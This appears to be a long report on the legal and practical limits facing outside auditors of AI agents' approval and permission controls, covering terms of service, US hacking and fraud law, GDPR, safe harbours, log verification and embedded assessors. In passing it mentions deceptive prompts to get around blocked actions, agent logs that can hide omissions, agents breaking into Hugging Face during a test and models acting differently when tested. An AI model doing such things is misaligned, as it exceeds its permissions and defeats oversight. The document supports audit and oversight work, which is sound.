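Donors should see the records before sending them. The consent form for *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), another study of donated ChatGPT histories, is a reasonable model because it listed the data, the purpose, the main risk and the right to withdraw at any time. The researchers also edited the prompts they quoted, for example by removing places that might show where someone lived. Data-protection law may require more, including a date for deleting the records.

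The program must still decide which actions to collect. Donors who pick their own examples will send the dramatic ones, as Mozilla's volunteers were asked to do. It is better to collect every action from a fixed period, say the previous two weeks, as The Markup's panel did with Facebook pages. Donors can still withhold sessions, but the program should count how many, because evidence from a donor who hides one session in fifty is very different from evidence from one who hides half.

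## Which laws and terms of service restrict these methods?

An outside auditor in the United States is much more likely to break a contract than a criminal law. Anyone who opens an account on an agent platform accepts its terms of service, and those terms prohibit several things that auditors routinely do. The usual penalty is losing the account. Criminal law becomes a real concern when an auditor lies to obtain something or keeps using a website after its owner has told them to stop. Auditors who collect other people's data must also follow data-protection law, which is especially demanding in Europe.

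### What users agree to

The most important contracts for the products in these audits are OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). Anthropic's terms also bind users to its *Usage Policy*. Anthropic says its consumer terms also apply to Claude Code and Cowork when people use them through a Free, Pro or Max plan.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
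|---|---|---|---|
| False identity | Users must register with "accurate and complete information" | Users must give "correct, current, and complete" account information | No "creating fake accounts" |
| Several accounts | No specific clause | No extra accounts to avoid detection or get around guardrails, and no automated sign-up | No specific clause |
| Automated access | No extracting data or output "automatically or programmatically" | No access "through automated or non-human means" without an API key or permission | No automated access that a page's robots.txt file or similar instructions disallow |
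| Reverse engineering | Prohibited, except where the law protects it | Prohibited, except where the law protects it | Prohibited for extracting trade secrets or other proprietary information, with the same exception |
| Testing safeguards | No bypassing "protective measures or safety mitigations" | No bypassing guardrails "without prior authorization" | No jailbreaking or "adversarial prompting" outside Google's own testing programs |

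The identity clauses are less restrictive than they look, because an auditor can register under their own name and use the invented persona only in the mailbox messages and files that the agent works on. A Gmail account in the persona's name is riskier, because Google could reasonably call it fake.

Under Anthropic's clause on multiple accounts, whether an auditor may open a second account depends on its purpose. Opening a free account and a Pro account to compare their defaults doesn't seem to break the clause, but opening a new account after a ban does.

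The restrictions on automation are the biggest obstacle. Anthropic prohibits automated access to the Claude app without permission. This covers programs that type prompts into the app and save the replies, like the one used in the FORGETMENOT study. Anthropic allows programs to connect directly to the model through its API, but this bypasses the app's permission menus, so an auditor can't test them that way. The alternative is to do everything by hand, which could take weeks for a large test.

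An auditor can test a safeguard through ordinary use, such as by asking an agent to delete a message when deletion is set to "Blocked". Writing a deceptive prompt to get around the block probably breaches the terms of service unless the company has agreed to it. Auditors need both tests because a control that stops only straightforward requests offers little protection. According to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* page, Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for attempts to circumvent its protections, so an auditor's account could attract attention quickly.

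Business customers can face broader restrictions. Google Cloud's *Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits testing its services "to find limitations or vulnerabilities" unless the customer's agreement expressly permits it. Read literally, this would stop a hospital from checking whether an approval setting works on the agents it pays for. Google seems unlikely to enforce it that way, but a cautious hospital lawyer might still advise against the test.

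### What happens after a breach

All three companies reserve the right to suspend accounts, which they can do without going to court. Users can appeal, but the company decides the outcome. A ban also destroys some of the auditor's work, because a replacement account lacks the history and saved approvals that made the old one worth testing.

A company can also sue. OpenAI sends most disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator replaces the judge, but it can still ask a court to stop unauthorised use of its services. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, users agree to cover losses and reasonable legal fees arising from their breaches, while Anthropic caps its own liability at the greater of $100 or six months of fees. OpenAI and Google ask only businesses and organisations, which probably include universities, to cover such costs, and only for claims by third parties.

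A contract claim can succeed even if a hacking claim fails. The company hiQ collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, concluded that this probably wasn't unauthorised access under federal hacking law. But the lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction.

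hiQ was a business that wanted LinkedIn's data for its own product, and a court might look more kindly on a researcher. When the social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over research that involved scraping, a federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, finding that X was mainly trying to punish the group for its criticism. X appealed. Even a winning defendant has to pay for lawyers and spend years worrying about the outcome.

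### When breaking the rules becomes hacking

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US law against hacking. It prohibits people from obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or by going beyond the access they have. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and companies can sue. A company that sues must usually show at least $5,000 in losses within a year, which a few dozen test emails are unlikely to cause. The most basic criminal offence has no such minimum.

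If breaking a website's terms makes access unauthorised, auditors who break them could be committing a federal crime, and so could someone who gives a false birthday when signing up.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant had used his database login to look up a licence plate for money, which police policy forbade. The Supreme Court ruled that he hadn't violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's ban on exceeding authorised access, because the ban covers entering parts of a computer that are off limits but not misusing parts a person may enter. In a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers can put part of a computer off limits, or whether contracts can too.

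The facts of *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) are closer to an audit of an agent platform. Christian Sandvig, who led the 2014 paper on audit designs, and several other researchers wanted to use fake profiles to test housing and job websites for racial and gender discrimination. They feared prosecution, so they sued the government. The judge ruled that breaking such websites' terms of service isn't a crime under the CFAA. Otherwise, he warned, the law would risk turning "each website into its own criminal jurisdiction". The ruling helps sock-puppet audits, but it came from one federal trial court, and other courts don't have to follow it.

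*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) is the case auditors should worry about. Power Ventures ran a website that let people view their social networks in one place. Facebook users gave it access to their accounts, which it used to send promotional messages. Facebook sent a letter demanding that it stop and blocked its IP address, but Power Ventures switched addresses and continued. The Ninth Circuit held that Power Ventures broke the CFAA by continuing after the letter, even though users had given it access. The court also wrote that breaking a website's terms isn't enough by itself to violate the CFAA.

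An auditor who quietly breaks a platform's terms is therefore in a much better position than one who ignores a letter telling them to stop. This gives the company under investigation a lot of power, since it sends the letter. ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), written with the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that such letters shouldn't decide whether someone has committed a crime. The brief supports Perplexity in a case that tested how far *Power Ventures* extends to AI agents.

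### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account, compare products and place orders. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and bar them from areas behind a login. In a letter dated October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser". The AI Agent Index found no documentation of how Comet identifies itself to websites, but cites third-party reports that Comet presents itself as Chrome.

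Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She found that Amazon was likely to win because it hadn't authorised Perplexity's access, even if Amazon's customers had agreed to it. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* reports that the order barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's protected systems and required it to delete the customer data it had collected there. Perplexity appealed the next day. Temporary stays kept the injunction from ever taking effect, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026).

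On August 4, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Its decision depended on how the Assistant works. The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on what to click. The browser on the user's computer then contacts Amazon. The law firm Wilson Sonsini sets out the court's reasoning in steps:

1. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.
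2. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions isn't the same as entering Amazon's computers. The user enters them, with the Assistant's help.
3. The Assistant can't be the one that breaks the law, because the CFAA applies to people and the Assistant is a tool.
4. The CFAA is also a criminal law, so courts should resolve doubts about its meaning in the defendant's favour. Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to prosecution.

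The California claim failed for the same reason. The court also thought Amazon had weak evidence of harm. One of Amazon's complaints was that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product for the customer.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but the court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the lower court, so Amazon could still win with better evidence or other claims.

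The judges limited their ruling, writing that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They didn't overturn *Power Ventures*, but distinguished it because Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to appear on Facebook. A company that exercises more control over its agent, or whose servers contact the website directly, could still lose. In a footnote, the court said Amazon remains free to regulate access through its terms of service.

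McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the decision as a clear improvement on the injunction. In comments on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman asked whether Amazon could take action against Perplexity's users if Perplexity isn't the one accessing Amazon.

### When the auditor is the user

An auditor who tests Comet on Amazon is one of those users. No court has ruled on an auditor in this position, so the rest of this subsection is inference from the cases above.

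The ruling protects the developer by treating the user as the person who accesses the website, but it doesn't establish that the user's access is authorised. The digital-rights group EFF celebrated the decision, partly because Amazon's theory could have exposed users to criminal liability. The judges were also concerned about that risk, which should help an auditor in court but doesn't guarantee immunity.

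The risk then depends on who owns the website and whether the auditor logs in. Auditing a site the auditor owns, such as the fake shop for testing purchases, poses no problem. Accessing public pages on someone else's site is also fairly safe in the Ninth Circuit under *hiQ*. If the auditor logs in to their own Amazon account, *Van Buren* suggests that the access is authorized because the password works. But the auditor has agreed to Amazon's rules on agents, so Amazon could close the account or sue for breach of contract.

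The legal risk increases sharply if Amazon writes to the auditor personally, or if the auditor gets around Amazon's block on the agent. Either situation would resemble *Power Ventures*, except that the auditor is using their own account. It is an open question whether a website can revoke a customer's permission to use an agent while leaving the customer's own access in place, and I would not want to risk a lawsuit over it.

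Where the browser runs also matters. Comet runs on the user's computer, but ChatGPT's agent mode sends requests from a remote browser. A court might then decide that OpenAI, or both OpenAI and the user, accessed the website. Two auditors who give different agents the same instruction could therefore be in different legal positions.

Agents can also do things nobody asked for. The CFAA covers only intentional access, which should help an auditor whose agent enters a restricted area on its own, but would help less if the experiment was designed to test whether the agent would do so. Anthropic's contract is stricter, since users accept responsibility for all of Claude's actions. Its usage policy also prohibits using Claude to circumvent other platforms' terms, so sending Claude to a shop that bans agents might breach both the shop's terms and Anthropic's.

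For most questions about permissions, an auditor can avoid these restrictions by using the fake shop. A real shop is necessary only to learn how an agent behaves on that particular site.

### False names and fraud

Researchers who are satisfied that their methods comply with hacking law may still run into anti-fraud laws. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler planned to test online age checks with disguises and various identity cards. They had designed the study around the CFAA, but their legal advisers found that anti-fraud laws were the harder problem. Their paper, *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025), argues that the same issue affects many common methods, including sock puppets and attacks on AI systems.

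The broadest of these laws is the federal ban on wire fraud, which means using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. The maximum sentence is 20 years in most cases. An auditor who invents a customer is deceiving the platform, but a conviction seems unlikely because the auditor usually wants information about the platform's behaviour and doesn't plan to take anything of value.

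Xiao and colleagues think it is too simple to say, as some older guidance on phishing research did, that researchers can't be committing fraud because they don't intend to benefit from their deception. In May 2025, after their paper came out, the Supreme Court ruled in *Kousisis v. United States* that a person can commit wire fraud by lying to win a contract, even without intending to cause the other side a financial loss. Paying the full subscription price is therefore not a complete defence for an auditor who lied to get the subscription. The lie would still have to matter to the transaction, and the auditor would have to be after money or property, which access to a chatbot isn't obviously.

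How an auditor sets up the accounts makes a big difference:

| Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|
| The auditor registers under their own name and pays with their own card | The auditor invents a company to get an enterprise trial |
| The invented person exists only in the test files and messages | The account uses a real person's name or documents |
| A colleague in Germany tests the European defaults | The auditor disguises their location to appear to be in Germany |

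Getting an enterprise trial for a made-up customer is the most awkward case, because the vendor's sales staff may spend hours on it. Finding a real customer willing to help is safer. Using real or altered identity documents raises the risk further, because separate criminal laws can apply.

The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would avoid charging people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't cover fraud, and a study of whether an agent asks before sending email may not count as security research.

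### Technical locks

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Software is copyrighted, so this can affect an auditor who wants to know what a desktop agent's code does. Decrypting part of a closed app to find its default permissions might count as circumvention, while reading a settings file on GitHub or an open-source agent's code does not.

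Michael and Roesner's check of the browser console is relatively harmless because the browser had already received the information, and the console is a standard tool for displaying it. An auditor who changes the app's code to reveal hidden requests has a weaker argument and may also break the contract's ban on reverse engineering.

Xiao and colleagues list several exceptions to the DMCA's ban, including ones for reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing. The Library of Congress can add temporary exceptions every three years, and has done so for good-faith security research. An auditor looking for a permission bypass may be able to use that exception, but it less clearly covers an auditor who only wants to document the defaults.

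In 2024 researchers asked for a new exception to the DMCA for studying bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Library of Congress refused, largely because the obstacles they described, such as account bans, came from the companies' control of their platforms and not from the DMCA. The refusal suggests that prompting a chatbot through its normal interface usually doesn't involve bypassing a technical access control, which leaves the contract as the auditor's main problem.

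### Other people's data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identifiable living person. It can also apply to American researchers if they monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. Data with the names deleted is still covered if the researchers can work out who someone is.

The GDPR requires anyone who collects personal data to have a legal basis, such as the person's consent, and to collect no more than their purpose requires. People who donate their logs to researchers can consent for themselves, but not for others whose messages appear in the logs, such as a friend who emailed them about a divorce. For the friend's data, the researchers need another basis, such as a public research task or a legitimate interest that outweighs the friend's privacy. They normally have to tell the friend about the collection, though the law allows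 exceptions for research when this would take disproportionate effort.

Data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation has extra legal protection, and all four kinds appear in ordinary mailboxes. An auditor who asks for complete agent logs will receive sensitive data about people who have never heard of the study. The minimal record from the previous section leaves out most of this data, though even that record may count as personal data about the donor. It is also unclear how much responsibility researchers bear for what their program does on the donor's computer before any data leaves it.

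Public data isn't exempt either. A GitHub repository's history contains programmers' names and email addresses, and programmers who publish them there haven't agreed to every later use. Researchers studying permission rules can usually discard the names once they have removed duplicate projects.

OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit users from sharing their login details, so researchers should never ask donors for them. Exporting one's own conversations is much easier to defend, because OpenAI's terms give users ownership of the output. But a program that copies replies from the screen could still break the clause on automatic extraction.

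### The Ad Observatory

The closest precedent for a crowdsourced audit that a platform didn't want is the Ad Observatory, a project by researchers at New York University. Volunteers installed a browser extension called Ad Observer, which copied the political ads they saw on Facebook and any information about why Facebook had shown them. Journalists and researchers could use this data to study how campaigns targeted voters.

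In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Facebook sent the researchers a letter demanding that they shut the project down and delete the data. The company argued that the extension broke its ban on automated collection. The researchers refused, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to its own tools for studying ads and posts.

Facebook said it was protecting people who hadn't agreed to take part, and cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose names were already public on their ads. Two days after Facebook disabled the accounts, an FTC official wrote that the settlement didn't prevent the company from "creating exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest".

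Facebook never sued, so no court decided whether it was right. It could still hurt the researchers because they depended on it for accounts and data, though the extension itself was harder to stop because it ran in volunteers' browsers. People auditing agents are vulnerable in the same way if they use the platform's accounts for their other work.

A later case is encouraging for this design. In 2022 a federal court found that BrandTotal's extension did not access Meta's servers under the CFAA when it passively collected data that Facebook had already sent to users' computers. An extension that only records approval prompts as they appear works in much the same way, but one that opens menus or requests pages by itself does not. Contract claims remain possible in either case.

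Privacy was Facebook's best argument, and agent platforms could make it more convincingly because an agent's log may contain someone's medical appointments, while a political ad is meant for the public. Auditors who collect only a few fields, publish their extension's code and explain how they handle third parties' data will be much harder to portray as a threat to users.

Legal threats can also stop research before it begins. The ACLU cites a 2023 survey of 167 researchers that identified more than 100 studies of X that researchers had cancelled, suspended or changed. Over half of the respondents worried that X might sue them over their findings or data. Researchers whose work was disrupted may have been especially likely to respond, but the number of affected studies is still large given that X sued very few people.

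### Risks by method

The table covers US law except where it mentions the GDPR. "Fairly settled" means the contract is clear or courts have given consistent guidance, though a new ruling could still change the answer. Safe harbours and legal rights of access can reduce some of these risks.

| Method | Fairly settled | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and archiving public documents | Reading is lawful, and in the Ninth Circuit automated copying of public pages probably isn't hacking | Whether a website's terms bind visitors who have never signed in |
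| Test accounts under the auditor's own name | The company can suspend accounts that break its rules on automation or safeguards | Whether a breach of terms can ever be a federal crime without a personal warning |
| Test accounts under false names | They break the registration rules of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google's ban on fake accounts | When a false name used for research counts as fraud |
| Sending an agent to a website | The auditor's own website is safe, and other sites can enforce their terms | Whether the user breaks hacking law by continuing after a letter or a block, and who "accesses" the site when the browser is remote |
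| Configuration files and source code | Reading public files involves no technical lock, but the GDPR can apply to names in them | How far the DMCA's exceptions cover opening up a closed app to study its permissions |
| Scanning for exposed installations | Getting past a password without permission is unlawful | Whether using an installation that has no password is unauthorised access |
| Donated logs | A donor's consent doesn't cover other people in the log under the GDPR | How much responsibility researchers have for processing on the donor's device |
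| Browser extensions | The platform can ban the researchers' accounts | Whether its terms can stop volunteers from recording what appears on their own screens |

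## What protection or inside access can auditors obtain?

Most of the available legal protection covers people who look for security flaws, and most inside access goes to a few organisations that the companies choose. An auditor who only wants to check whether an agent asks before sending an email can't rely on either.

### Safe harbours

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies make two promises to people who test their public systems in good faith. Under a legal safe harbour, a company wouldn't take legal action against researchers who followed its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it wouldn't suspend their accounts over the tests. The technical safe harbour matters more to most auditors, because a company can close an account far more easily than it can sue.

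People who misuse a model could claim to be doing research, so Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let trusted universities or nonprofits decide who gets a protected account, or at least give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. They thought companies' own researcher programmes were a poor substitute, because admission can depend on knowing the right employees. Much of their evidence comes from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

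The US Justice Department's 2022 policy on hacking charges is narrower than this proposal. It protects only good-faith security research, which it defines as accessing a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability". The researcher must also try to avoid harm and use the results mainly to promote security or safety. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing the researcher or closing their account. An agent that sends an email despite a "Blocked" setting plausibly has a security flaw, but a reckless default setting that works as designed probably doesn't count as one.

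HackerOne, which runs programmes for companies that invite outsiders to report flaws, had pressed the department to clarify how the policy applies to AI. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". In January, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard text that its customers can adopt to fill the gap.

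Under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a company promises not to sue or report good-faith researchers, even if they bypass its technical protections. It also exempts them "on a limited basis" from terms of service that would interfere with the research. If someone else sues them, the company will state that the research was in good faith. The statement defines good-faith research more broadly than the Justice Department does, since it includes testing for an "unintended outcome" as well as for a flaw or vulnerability. The results must still be used mainly to make the system or its users safer.

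HackerOne's text doesn't mention audits of permissions, so the answers below are a reading of its wording:

| What the auditor does | Does the statement cover it? |
|---|---|
| Tests whether an agent sends email without the approval that its setting requires | Very likely, because a missing prompt would be a flaw or an unintended outcome |
| Writes a deceptive prompt to get around a blocked action | Probably, if the test harms nobody |
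| Records the default permissions of a new account | Unclear, because the company intended those defaults |
| Sends the agent to somebody else's online shop | Only as far as the agent is concerned, because the shop has promised nothing |
| Collects logs from volunteers | Doubtful, because the researcher may never use the AI system |

An auditor could strengthen the third case by framing the work as a comparison with the company's documents, since a mismatch would be a flaw. The auditor also has to report the research to the company while its programme is active, even if the audit finds nothing wrong. The statement contains no explicit promise to leave accounts open, although the exemption from the terms of service may imply one. HackerOne tells researchers to contact the company first if they are unsure, and an auditor of defaults should do that and keep the reply.

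No agent company has visibly signed up so far. HackerOne's launch announcement named Anthropic as a customer but named no adopters, and customers have to opt in. Companies that opt in can display a banner on their HackerOne profile, so an auditor can look for it and save a dated copy of the page.

The companies' own programmes are narrower. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI selects and commissions the outside testers in its network, some of whom work as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy covers testing for the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, and researchers must coordinate with the company before publishing. Neither arrangement suits a survey of default settings very well.

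### European access rights

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data, but only from services that the European Commission has designated as very large online platforms or search engines. The threshold is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, researchers who study "systemic risks" can ask a designated company for data that is already public on its service. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access.

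Researchers who want internal data apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the company a request. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. The regulator makes the final decision.

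This would be a powerful tool for auditing permissions. The law's list of systemic risks includes harm to fundamental rights such as privacy and consumer protection, so a study of how often assistants email people without approval could qualify. Auditors could also obtain prevalence figures that outsiders otherwise get only when a company chooses to release them.

The difficulty is that this access covers only services the Commission has designated. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold, and the Commission began to consider designating it. At the end of 2025 it hadn't designated ChatGPT or any other product sold mainly as an agent. This can change quickly, so an auditor should check the Commission's published list of designated services before applying. If the Commission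 designates only ChatGPT's search feature, OpenAI could argue that the agent's email permissions fall outside the law. It may be easier to get access to an agent built into a service already on the list, such as Google Search or Amazon's store.

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission separate powers that outside researchers can't use. Since August 2026, the Commission can demand documents from companies that make general-purpose AI models and evaluate the models itself, with access to source code if necessary. It can appoint independent experts to help, but nobody can apply for access to run their own study. These powers also mainly cover models, whereas an approval prompt is usually part of the product built around the model.

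### Which claims need inside records?

An auditor who does get access still has to know which records to ask for. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adapts a method from professional auditing. A claim about an agent is auditable only if four things are settled before anyone looks at the evidence:

- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
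- the records that would settle it, who writes each one, and whether the auditor can get them
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The claim "A person approves every external email" fails this test. Zhao replaces it with a claim about every email with an attachment that a company's agent sent outside the company in March. Each email had to fall within a permission that a signed-in person had approved beforehand, and the permission had to name the recipient and identify the attachment. An auditor can judge the claim "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable", and has to name the missing record if the verdict is "undecidable".

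An agent platform often keeps the evidence of its own good behaviour, so it matters who writes each record. In Zhao's invented example, the agent's chat window logged that a user had confirmed an email to a press address, but the separate server that issues permissions had no approval for it. The email therefore broke the policy, even though the user may well have deliberately clicked "confirm".

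Zhao applies the method to six common claims. The last column below is an inference about an auditor who has only a test account:

| Claim | Records that would settle it | What a test account can add |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed agent is the one we documented | Versions of the model, tools and controls used in each run | Behaviour that conflicts with the documents |
| Every external action is logged | The log, and a second record that the agent doesn't write | The second record, for the auditor's own mailbox |
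| A person approves every external message | Approvals recorded by a separate system, tied to each message | A message sent without a prompt |
| The agent follows a given policy | The policy's text and version, plus the records for the two claims above | A breach of the policy |
| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | Signatures checked against another party's copy, and a second record | Very little |
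| Our evaluation shows that the agent catches excessive permissions | The exact version tested, and results compared with a trivial method | A repeat of the test, if the company publishes it |

A test account can provide evidence against most of these claims but can't confirm that they hold for all the company's users.

### Is the deployed agent the documented one?

Suppose a company says that the email assistant it ran on December 1 was the one described in its help pages. An auditor would need a record of each session that identifies the model, the descriptions of the tools it could call, and the controls in force, such as the approval rule and the automatic reviewer. The test for one session is then:

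*session matches = same model AND same tool descriptions AND same controls as documented*

A mismatch in any part contradicts the claim, and a missing identifier makes it undecidable.

An outside auditor might see the model's name in a menu, but the name isn't enough to identify the version being tested, because the company could rewrite the automatic reviewer's instructions overnight without changing it. If the assistant sends a test email without the confirmation prompt described on the help page, the page was wrong about that session. Sessions that match the page, however, don't show which version other users had.

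Inside records may not settle the question either, because the company may never have documented the controls. Zhao points out that a draft US government template for public AI documentation covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work. Even with a perfect record of which approval rule ran on December 1, an auditor could have no published version to compare it with.

### Is every external action logged?

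An auditor can't tell from the platform's log alone whether it lists every email the agent sent, however carefully the company protects the log. Suppose the log lists two emails, *a* and *b*. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent *c*, which nobody logged. The log is identical in both cases, so the auditor must reach the same verdict on the claim that the log is complete. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent *c*, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

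Companies often offer signed logs as a solution. In a hash chain, each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so someone with an independent copy of a recent fingerprint can detect later changes. But the fingerprints don't reveal an event that was never logged. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log revealed none, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

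To check a log of an agent's emails, the auditor needs a second record from a system that every email must pass through, such as a mail server, and must check each record against the other. A log entry with no matching email may be a failed attempt, while an email with no log entry may be an unlogged action or may come from a person using the same account. In Zhao's example, a signed log lists three emails and the mail server shows four, so the auditor can't determine whether the agent sent the fourth until another record identifies the sender.

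With a test mailbox that nobody else uses, an auditor can rule out a human sender and already has the second record, but still lacks the platform's log. For the public as a whole, the platform has the log, but Google, Microsoft and other mail companies have the delivery records, so even someone with full access to the platform's servers couldn't confirm the claim without those companies' help. A mail server also wouldn't record a message that the agent typed into a website's contact form.

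Zhao's examples are invented, and nobody has yet tested the method on a real agent. Its proofs also assume that the second record is accurate. The point about logs still matters, because European law will soon lead to many more of them. The AI Act will require "high-risk" systems to be able to record events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. It doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, and an ordinary email assistant may not count as high-risk.

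### Embedded assessors

In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors.

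The terms vary a lot. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes Anthropic, gives the terms for METR's work there. For OpenAI, the clearest accounts are the assessors' own, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

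| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected safety tests, and transcripts |
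| Control of the report | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes two reports | Transluce has editorial control |
| What the company can remove | Information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Transluce can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full report. OpenAI approves the members of Transluce's team and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce plans to publish which requests OpenAI refused.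 Transluce takes no payment. It writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is normal for security flaws, but in an audit of permissions it could mean that the public learns about a missing prompt only after the company has fixed it.

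METR's work at Anthropic is an early example of how redaction affects a report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, not just information in the narrow categories it had announced. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose these removals and published a table describing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

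A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, because the information could help other AI developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Readers can therefore learn METR's conclusions and that it saw good evidence, but they have to trust its judgement of that evidence.

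### Access and independence

Assessors embedded in a company could find risks that don't show up in the finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model can do damage while it is still inside the company, long before its release. It cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test. Risk also depends on procedures that outsiders can't see, such as monitoring, which may not cover every place where the company runs a model. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

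The argument about procedures also applies to agent permissions, since only someone with inside access can read an automatic reviewer's instructions and decisions. Anthropic adds that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to attackers. Letting a few outsiders see that material is better than keeping it entirely internal.

Critics doubt that the assessors are independent enough for this to work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges notes that the rules for financial auditors would probably exclude people with such ties. Anthropic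 compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks, but a bank has no power to remove its examiners.

Critics also complain that OpenAI hasn't delivered the access it promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it doesn't meet the pledge made by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily. He is less sure about Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

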